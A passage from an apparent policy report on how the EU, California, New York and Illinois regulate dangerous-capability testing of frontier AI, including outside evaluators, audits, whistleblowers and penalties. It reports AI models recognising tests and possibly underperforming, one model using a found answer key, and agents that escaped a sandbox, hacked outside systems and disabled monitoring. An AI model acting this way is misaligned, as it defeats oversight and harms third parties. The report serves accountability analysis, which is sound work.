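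This gives developers a reason to imagine weak attackers. If Marlow's scenarios featured only amateurs with $20 to spend, Marlow would have to match very little, although the general duty to use state-of-the-art techniques would still apply. It would be better to report how performance changes with the amount of computation, as McFadyen and colleagues suggest. The results at each compute budget would give an idea of what attackers with similar funding could do, so the AI Office could apply its own view of who the attackers are.

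The Code also covers the testers and their working conditions:

- **Skill:** teams must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the danger. A relevant PhD or three years' work in the field would normally count.
- **Time:** at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Access:** testers must have adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's reasoning and internal activity.
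- **Resources:** they need enough computation for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can tell whether the model failed a task because of a software bug or a refusal.

The more a developer's decision depends on its safeguards, the more thoroughly the developer must test them. Marlow could release Marlow 4 only because it expected account monitoring to stop most gangs, so it had to try hard to defeat the monitoring.

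All these criteria apply to the full assessment before release. The lighter tests that developers run during training don't have to meet them, which matters if a company uses a model internally for months before selling it.

Outsiders have already used the criteria to compare companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) checked what eight developers had reported about their elicitation against the Code's requirements. It looked for details such as flexible token limits in hacking tests. The AI Office would have a reason to question a developer that reports less than its competitors, though that developer may have tested just as much.

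### Models that recognise a test

More computation doesn't help if the model is holding back. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In one case that Anthropic reported in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web research benchmark it was probably taking, found the answer key and used it.

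A model's output doesn't always show that it has recognised a test. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text and found signs of recognition in about 26 percent of problems from a coding benchmark, 16 percent of a test involving destructive actions, and under 1 percent of real conversations. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models, found that training against covert behaviour reduced it but also made models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed this awareness, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the test.

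Vishwarupe and colleagues define the difference as:

evaluation differential = rate in test conditions − rate in ordinary use

Suppose a developer promises that its model will deceive users in no more than 10 percent of some class of tasks, and measures a rate of 5 percent. Other evidence suggests that the test understates the rate in ordinary use by 20 percentage points, which would put that rate at 25 percent. Running the same test a thousand more times would make the 5 percent estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

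A positive result is more reliable than a negative one. If Marlow 5 takes over a simulated network, it can do so under those conditions, whether or not it knew about the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability or it may be underperforming. This is a problem for legal requirements because a developer that wants to release a model usually relies on negative results.

If the law sets a fixed test or lets developers use their own method, a low score can satisfy it even if the model recognised the test, unless the rules require someone to check whether it did. The EU Code addresses this problem by requiring state-of-the-art techniques to minimise deception during evaluations, and it counts detecting a test and deliberately doing worse as deception.

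It is much less clear which techniques are good enough. One option is to give the model the same task twice, once as an obvious test and once disguised as ordinary work. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) notes that neither the AI Act nor the draft US guidance on benchmarks requires testing in paired formats. That study measured properties such as truthfulness and flattery, so it doesn't show how much the format affects tests for weapons or hacking capabilities. A realistic disguise may also be impossible for some dangerous tasks, in which case the developer has to set a safety margin that allows for the uncertainty.

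### The missing technical standards

Few of the "standardised protocols and tools" mentioned in the EU AI Act's *Article 55* exist yet for dangerous capabilities. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, describes safety benchmarks for the Code's four main risks as still in development.

European standards bodies have been working on other parts of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard to support the Act, which covers quality management for companies that provide AI systems. The standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, when the EU's Official Journal published a decision on standards for high-risk systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. High-risk systems are products such as hiring software. The other standards the European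 Commission has requested also concern these systems, so following any of these standards doesn't give a developer a legal presumption that its pathogen test was adequate.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which OpenAI names in its framework, covers how a company manages AI. The Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions a poor match for the Act's quality management rules. A company could also have excellent management procedures and still give its model too few tokens in a hacking test.

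US guidance is closer to the subject but voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft from CAISI in January 2026 and acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* presents a companion report on statistical validity. In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* proposed a method for designing tests of any AI system. The method is probably too broad to settle an argument about one hacking test.

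In July 2026, an international network of government testing bodies published best practices for automated evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026), but these don't cover how to build an evaluation. This work also largely leaves out trials with novices and human red-teaming, which provide some of the most useful evidence about pathogens and safeguards.

These documents could still gain some legal force in California, where a large developer that promised in its framework to follow NIST's guidance would have to keep that promise.

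### What chemical testing settled first

Chemical regulators faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when US officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a major toxicology contractor, had fabricated results. The Food and Drug Administration issued rules on good laboratory practice in 1978, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its own principles in 1981.

Under these rules, a laboratory must write a study plan before it starts and put one named person in charge. Quality assurance staff who aren't involved in the study check the work, the laboratory keeps the raw data, and government inspectors can audit it. Separate OECD guidelines explain how to run the tests, including how to choose the doses. OECD countries generally must accept one another's safety data if the laboratory followed both sets of rules.

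AI regulators could copy the rules on conduct before anyone agrees on the best tests. If Marlow had to record its token budget in advance, it couldn't easily run a test with 50 million tokens, dislike the result and present the 2.5-million-token test as its main evidence. The EU Code requires developers to set their risk tiers in advance and report all relevant results, but it doesn't clearly require a fixed plan for each evaluation.

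Good laboratory practice doesn't guarantee a good test, though. Some academic scientists complained that regulators trusted industry studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, because those studies followed these rules, even though other studies used more sensitive methods. Marlow could likewise keep perfect records of a test that was too weak. Unlike a chemical, an AI model may also recognise that it's being tested and behave differently.

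### Should the law stay vague?

The best argument for an open norm is that a reasonable fixed number can quickly become outdated. According to the institute and Irregular, larger token budgets rarely changed the results of hacking tests until recently, because models got stuck early. That began to change with models released in November 2025, four months after the EU published its Code. If the drafters had fixed a budget of 2.5 million tokens, many experts would probably have found it reasonable, but it would have been out of date by the end of the year. The Code instead says developers should adapt the amount of computation used during the test, so it covered the change without an amendment. It also lets developers use a better or cheaper method if they find one.

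But a company can't easily plan for a duty to be at the "forefront" of research when nobody has announced where the forefront is. Punishing the company afterwards may be unfair if experts disagreed at the time. The norm also depends on a regulator with enough skilled staff to notice a weak test. Without one, developers would decide for themselves what is adequate, much as they do in California, but the public would have less detail about what they had promised.

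Regular guidance would reduce these problems. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in exceptional cases. Hacking tests change faster than that, so the AI Office would also need to issue guidance between reviews.

Such guidance could be precise without fixing a number. For hacking, the guidance could be to keep raising the token budget until the score stops improving or the cost exceeds what the relevant attackers could pay. The institute is working on something similar, a "minimum informative budget", which it would find by checking whether more computation still lets a model solve harder tasks. The main difficulty is cost, because a developer might spend a great deal before the score levelled off. In the institute's tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same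 number of percentage points to the success rate.

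## Does the law require testing by outsiders?

A developer may not notice that it gave its model too little computation in a hacking test, or may prefer to ignore the problem. An outside tester has less reason to ignore it. Signatories of the EU Code must normally have outside testers evaluate a model before they release it. California and New York only require large developers to disclose how far they used outsiders. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028, but an audit can be quite different from a test.

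### Testing, auditing and certifying

Suppose Marlow hires three outsiders because of Marlow 5's pathogen results. A biologist repeats the novice trial and measures the uplift. An auditor reads Marlow's framework, in which Marlow promises to run such a trial before each release, and checks whether it did. A certifier compares Marlow's practices with an official standard and issues a certificate that might protect Marlow in a lawsuit.

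If the framework accepts an uplift of up to 30 points, the auditor can truthfully report full compliance even if the biologist has found an uplift of 25. News reports and even law firms often use "audit" for both the auditor's job and the biologist's, which makes some laws sound stricter than they are. None of the laws in the table gives anyone the certifier's job, though some proposals would.

| Regime | Testing by outsiders | Audit by outsiders |
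|---|---|---|
| EU Code (signatories) | Required for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | Only "as appropriate" |
| EU AI Act without the Code | Not expressly required, but the Commission can appoint testers | Not required |
| California and New York | Developer discloses how far it used them | Not required |
| Illinois | Developer discloses how far it used them | Yearly from 2028 |

### The EU Code's rule and its exceptions

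The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators for a risk on which the model counts as similarly safe or safer. It is also excused if it started looking for evaluators early, promptly notified those it identified, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. The chapter gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search.

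A developer that uses the second exception must justify doing so in its Model Report and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't specify how much. If Marlow had found no outsider to test Marlow 4's hacking, it could have lowered its 25 percent trigger to 24 percent and claimed to have allowed for the uncertainty.

A developer could also benefit from the exception by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. Marlow might allow two weeks, pay badly and demand a broad confidentiality agreement, then report that its search had failed. The Code requires adequate time and access for outside evaluators, so the AI Office would have grounds to object, but it would have to look at the terms as well as the result of the search.

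An evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. A firm that got most of its income from Marlow would clearly fail this test, but it is less clear whether a firm would fail if it got a tenth of its income from Marlow and hoped to earn more.

Outside evaluators can't block a release. But Marlow has to attach any reports they have made available, subject to confidentiality, and explain whether and how their findings influenced its decision, so the AI Office would probably learn of any objections.

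The rules for testing after release are more favorable to outsiders. Unless the model is similarly safe or safer, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer can't train its models on their tests without permission. It also promises not to take legal or technical retaliation against evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately endangering the public. Without this protection, a researcher who attacks a model's safeguards without permission may be breaking the company's terms of use, and could lose access or face a legal claim.

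The developer's disclosure procedure can't delay publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing the findings would materially increase the risk. A working method of getting past pathogen safeguards would probably qualify, so Marlow could delay the most alarming findings for longest. An evaluator could often avoid the longer delay by publishing the conclusion without the method.

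All of this comes from the Code. Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't mention outsiders. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but don't impose duties, mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". Meta, which didn't sign the Code, could therefore argue that tests by its own staff are enough.

### The clauses that California and New York dropped

California has twice come close to requiring yearly audits. The first bill, SB 1047, was vetoed. In July 2025 a State Assembly committee added a milder version to SB 53. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), auditors would have checked each year whether large developers followed their own protocols. The requirement would have begun in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

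The audit requirement was still in the bill in late August, when Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025) listed it as section 22757.14. In the law that Newsom signed a month later, that section instead requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required a yearly audit, but its sponsors removed it before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025.

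SB 53 also lost a clause that would have required almost no extra work from developers. Under the July draft, a transparency report had to disclose how much access an outside tester got before release and for how long, whether the tester was independent, and what limits the developer had placed on its work or on what it could reveal. The enacted text, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Marlow can write that an outside firm tested Marlow 5 for biological risks. Under the draft, it would also have had to disclose that the firm had three days, saw only the public version and needed Marlow's permission to publish.

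The expert report behind SB 53 warned that "transparency alone is insufficient", citing the tobacco companies' success in distorting public understanding. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes this passage and argues that, unless the law requires third-party verification, the state may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The group is probably right about broken promises, since an auditor would probably discover that Marlow had skipped its novice trial. But a compliance audit wouldn't help much if Marlow had run a weak trial that its framework allowed.

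### What the Illinois auditor will check

Illinois is so far the only state that requires an outside audit of frontier developers, under a law Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones.

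Lawyers describe the audit differently. Latham & Watkins call it a compliance audit, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models", and Crowell & Moring write that the auditors will examine model risks and mitigations. Latham's narrower description is safer to plan around, but the phrase "best practices" leaves some room for a broader audit. If good auditors come to repeat a sample of a developer's tests, as financial auditors recount some of the stock in a warehouse, a developer might find it hard to hire one who only reads documents.

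Accepted auditing standards currently exist for company accounts, but they don't cover how many tokens a model needs in a hacking test. The ban on financial interests presumably doesn't apply to the audit fee, because otherwise auditors couldn't be paid. Auditors will therefore have a financial incentive to please their clients.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The best evidence on what outsiders can find comes from a voluntary arrangement. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplied six people with equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions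 of certain sensitive findings but can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

METR's first report under these terms came out on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which the EU Code lists among the possible sources of systemic risk. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

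Access mattered here because Anthropic had described its progress differently in public and in private. In its public report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was arguably true, but people who saw only that statement could not have known how close it was to being false.

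The public still can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other AI developers. That is plausible for details of how the company trains its models, but readers have to trust METR that the redactions don't hide something else.

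METR was at least free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A legislature could easily copy this rule. California requires developers to describe their own redactions, but gives an outside evaluator no right to tell the public what a developer made it leave out.

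### OpenAI's agreements, and METR's earlier work

OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists outside assessments of hacking, deception, and the model's ability to work autonomously for long periods and plan laboratory work. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

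A request for delay is weaker than a veto, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may find it hard to refuse. The agreed scope could matter more, because even a completely independent evaluator might never look at the pathogen results if the agreement covers deception but not pathogens.

METR used a different design for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Several companies shared their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. METR assessed the companies rather than individual models, and it intends to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not there has been a release. This design covers the period when a company is already using a powerful model that nobody outside has seen, which legal duties to test tend to miss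 because most are tied to a release.

### Is METR independent enough?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't remove their supervisors.

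The objection about social ties is serious, and the existing rules on independence mostly don't address it. The Illinois rule concerns financial interests, and the EU definition mentions conflict-of-interest policies but not friendships. In its November report, METR told the public that Anthropic had withheld most of the key evidence and that one of the company's statements could have been more informative. This is some evidence against the charge that METR can't be critical, but it doesn't show what METR would do if it found something that could stop a release.

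Money seems to be less of a problem for METR than it would be for a firm that depended on audit fees. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But only an organization with donors can be funded this way, and a law that required hundreds of outside evaluations would have to rely on firms that charge for them.

Making access a legal duty would address the concern that developers can withdraw it. Until a government does so, these arrangements are useful mainly as trials of the terms a law might set.

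### Are there enough people to do it?

Developers and officials have often said that few people are qualified to do this work. How many would a legal duty need? The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Take ten companies that each release two models a year, and suppose outsiders must test each model for the Code's four listed risks. If every test took as much work as METR's project at Anthropic, or 2.5 people for 11 weeks, the total would be:

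10 × 2 × 4 × 27.5 = 2,200 person-weeks a year

That is about 48 people working 46 weeks each. At $500,000 a person, they would cost $24 million a year, plus computing and the developers' own engineering support. The salaries are very little for the companies involved, so the total doesn't look impossible. Staffing is harder, because some of the 48 must know how to run a pathogen trial and others how to attack a network, and several companies may want them in the same month. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, told EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Without an agreed method, testers with full access could reach different conclusions about the same model.

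Leaks are another worry, because deep access makes an evaluator a target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working on the developer's own equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, keeps secrets in one place, but it makes the evaluator depend on the company it is evaluating for computers and workspace.

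### Building an auditing profession

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed making audits comparable by defining four levels of assurance. These range from audits of limited length to continuous checking designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. A law could then require a particular level, and readers would know roughly how far to trust a clean report. The top level is well beyond what METR's published terms with Anthropic allow, since an auditor that expected deception could hardly let the company decide what to show it.

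Developers can currently choose a lenient evaluator. Under the EU Code, the developer judges whether an evaluator is qualified, and under the Illinois law it chooses its own auditor. Licensing evaluators would address this problem, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have the government license verifiers for the largest companies.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centers instead of private firms as outside assessors for the classified hacking tests under Executive Order 14409. The Defense Department would appoint the centers, which could include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a security center run by the nonprofit MITRE. The director of the National Security Agency now helps set the standard for a covered model and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.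 The centers don't need money from the developers because their agreements with their government sponsors restrict outside work. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, which would hold down the cost. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

This proposal addresses conflicts of interest with developers well, but is weaker on the problem of the government checking itself. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. A center might hesitate to report that its sponsor's benchmark was poor. The proposal also concerns hacking, and a center that is excellent at breaking into networks may have nobody who can judge whether a novice's laboratory plan would work.

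## How can broken testing duties be detected and punished?

Suppose Marlow promises in its California framework to run a novice trial before each release. It could then release Marlow 5 without a trial, weaken the trial by using only six people, or misreport an uplift of 25 percentage points as 5. State officials may never find out.

### Where the evidence could come from

| Source of evidence | Could it reveal a skipped test? | A weak test? | A misreported result? |
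|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Yes, if the framework promised the test and the report omits it | Only if the report describes the method | Rarely |
| Incident reports | Indirectly, after something goes wrong | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| Employees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside testers and auditors | Yes, with access to internal records | Yes, if their agreed scope covers the method | Yes, with access to raw results |
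| The regulator's own test | No | Yes | Yes, if the gap is large |

Published documents are the easiest to check, because anyone can compare a developer's framework with its report on a model. Incident reports come late and depend on the developer noticing the incident. In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it days later. The European Commission can test a model itself, but California and New York have no such power.

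Officials wouldn't need to check every test. Suppose a company reports 20 evaluations in a year but actually skipped five of them. An inspector picks four at random and asks for the raw records. The chance of picking at least one that never happened is:

1 − (15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 × 12/17) ≈ 72 percent

The company could forge the missing records. Forgery would be harder if the company had to send the state a cryptographic fingerprint of each log on the day of the test. A fingerprint is a short code that no longer matches the file if anyone edits it. But fingerprints wouldn't reveal a bad run that the company never logged. Neither California nor New York requires spot checks or fingerprints.

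### What employees can safely report

Employees can detect all three kinds of breach, so their legal protection matters a lot. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report that the company has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe this and must report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

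These protections cover only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They would cover a scientist on Marlow's novice trial, but not an accountant who noticed that Marlow had never paid any participants. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the accountant for reporting a suspected violation to the government.

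The legislature also removed contractors from the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that such late amendments weakened safeguards critics had wanted. Removing contractors is serious because a biologist from an outside testing firm may be the first to see a bad result. Employees who qualify can sue, but only for injunctions and attorneys' fees (Regulatory Oversight, 2025), so a researcher who lost a year's salary couldn't recover it as damages under these provisions.

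New York's law has no whistleblower protections. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 and protects contractors and former workers as well as employees.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how much the list of permitted recipients could matter. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR, the outside evaluator, was the job, and that OpenAI objected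 to how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Even if the researchers' account is right, SB 53 might not protect them, because the law doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports. A researcher who told METR that a test was too weak could therefore have less protection than one who told the Attorney General, even though METR would understand the problem much faster. No court or agency has publicly found that OpenAI broke the whistleblower rules.

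### Penalties for large developers

The penalty clause in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026) covers four kinds of breach by a large developer:

- failing to publish or send a required document that complies with the law
- making a prohibited false or misleading statement
- failing to report an incident
- failing to comply with its own framework.

In California, the penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million for each one, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lists the same violations, and New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. California's bill once had a maximum of $10 million, and Morrison Foerster reports that amendments cut New York's maximums from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

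SB 53 bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also can't mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. If Marlow measured an uplift of 25 points but reported 5, it would clearly violate the law. Calling a six-person trial "rigorous" would be harder to punish because the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. To defeat that defense, the state would probably need internal messages showing that Marlow's staff knew the trial was too small.

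### Is a million dollars enough?

Take a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue. The maximum penalties for one violation are:

- **EU:** 3 percent × $20 billion = $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue
- **California:** $1 million, or about 26 minutes' revenue

A company that cared only about money would compare what it gains from a violation with the expected penalty:

expected penalty = probability of a penalty × size of the penalty

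Suppose skipping a novice trial lets a developer launch a model three weeks early and earn an extra $30 million. A $600 million fine would make skipping the trial unprofitable if the chance of having to pay exceeded 5 percent. A single $1 million penalty wouldn't, even if the developer were certain to pay it.

Fines for separate violations can add up, however. If the developer skipped the trial for ten models and published a misleading report on each, California might count 20 violations and seek $20 million. New York could seek $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other 19, or $58 million. California's SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, and it has no daily penalty for each day the developer fails to run the trial.

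The comparison also makes the EU look tougher than it has been so far. The $600 million is a maximum, and by early December 2026 the Commission had not publicly fined any developer under these rules. A small fine that a company expects can deter it more than a huge one it considers very unlikely.

Reputational damage may matter more than either fine. A bank or hospital might drop a supplier that a court found had lied about safety tests, and the supplier's skilled researchers might leave. But customers and staff can react only to violations they hear about, so this penalty also depends on detection.

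### The complaints about OpenAI's frameworks

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the "high" level for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against behavior such as deception, sabotage of safety research and hiding abilities (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project said OpenAI had apparently released the model without them.

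OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law and that the watchdog had misread the framework, though it accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". It had said in its safety report on the model that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

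OpenAI's reading might be correct, but if ambiguity is a valid defense, developers have another reason to keep their frameworks vague. Courts often interpret unclear contract terms against the party that drafted them, but SB 53 has no such rule.

A second complaint in September looks stronger. In its newer Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promised to assign risk tiers to its models, including for loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company published no such tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It also said the Preparedness Framework, which it did apply to these models, remained the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control.

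If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it may have broken its own framework. If it assigned them but left them out of its public reports, those reports may not comply with the law. The state would still have to show that each model exceeded the compute threshold. By early December, California had not announced a suit or penalty under SB 53's penalty clause over either complaint, and New York's final law was not yet in force.

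### Did anyone report the break-ins?

There is no public record of OpenAI or Anthropic filing a report under SB 53 about the incidents in which their models hacked outside systems. The state keeps these reports confidential, so one could exist, though the law probably didn't require one for the attack on Hugging Face. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Those authorities may not include the state office that receives SB 53 reports.

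SB 53's exclusion applies to deception during a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was testing hacking, so KQED overstates the exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes this kind of test. The bigger obstacle was the requirement of actual harm. The California Legislature analysis shows that legislators added this requirement to some categories of incident while amending the bill.

A later disclosure comes closer to the law's definition. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent deceived OpenAI to do this, and that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company would have had 15 days to tell the state. It is not public whether OpenAI told the state, and the state's anonymized yearly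 summaries may not show it either.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, August 2026).

### Lawsuits under older laws

Officials have relied on general powers to investigate the attack. On 3 August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also mentions reports of a Federal Trade Commission probe of OpenAI and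 other developers.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that it tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, the investigation uncovered a pattern that the state's incident reporting rules may never have revealed. Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

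OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint about being singled out is partly fair, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI withheld information. The court has not yet decided whether any of the allegations are true.

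The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. These older laws have no compute threshold and don't require 50 casualties. They would let a judge order OpenAI to change how it contains and monitors models during tests.

The penalties could be larger too. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. At $2,500, it would take 240,000 violations to reach the EU's $600 million.

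Four days before Bonta sued, nonprofits including Public Citizen filed their own case under the Unfair Competition Law against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, citing company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

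Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under this law, and they must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct they challenge. The nonprofits may be able to show such a loss, because the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to respond to a threat to its mission. Persuading a judge to halt the work of five companies will be much harder, though a judge could more easily order one company to run a test it had publicly promised.

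## Should testing protect a developer from lawsuits?

Most people harmed in an AI-assisted attack would want compensation, which civil penalties don't provide. If they sued, a developer that had tested its model would argue that it had been careful. Several bills would go further by giving such a developer a safe harbor, which protects it from some liability if it meets stated conditions. As of early December 2026, none of the bills described below had become law with that protection intact.

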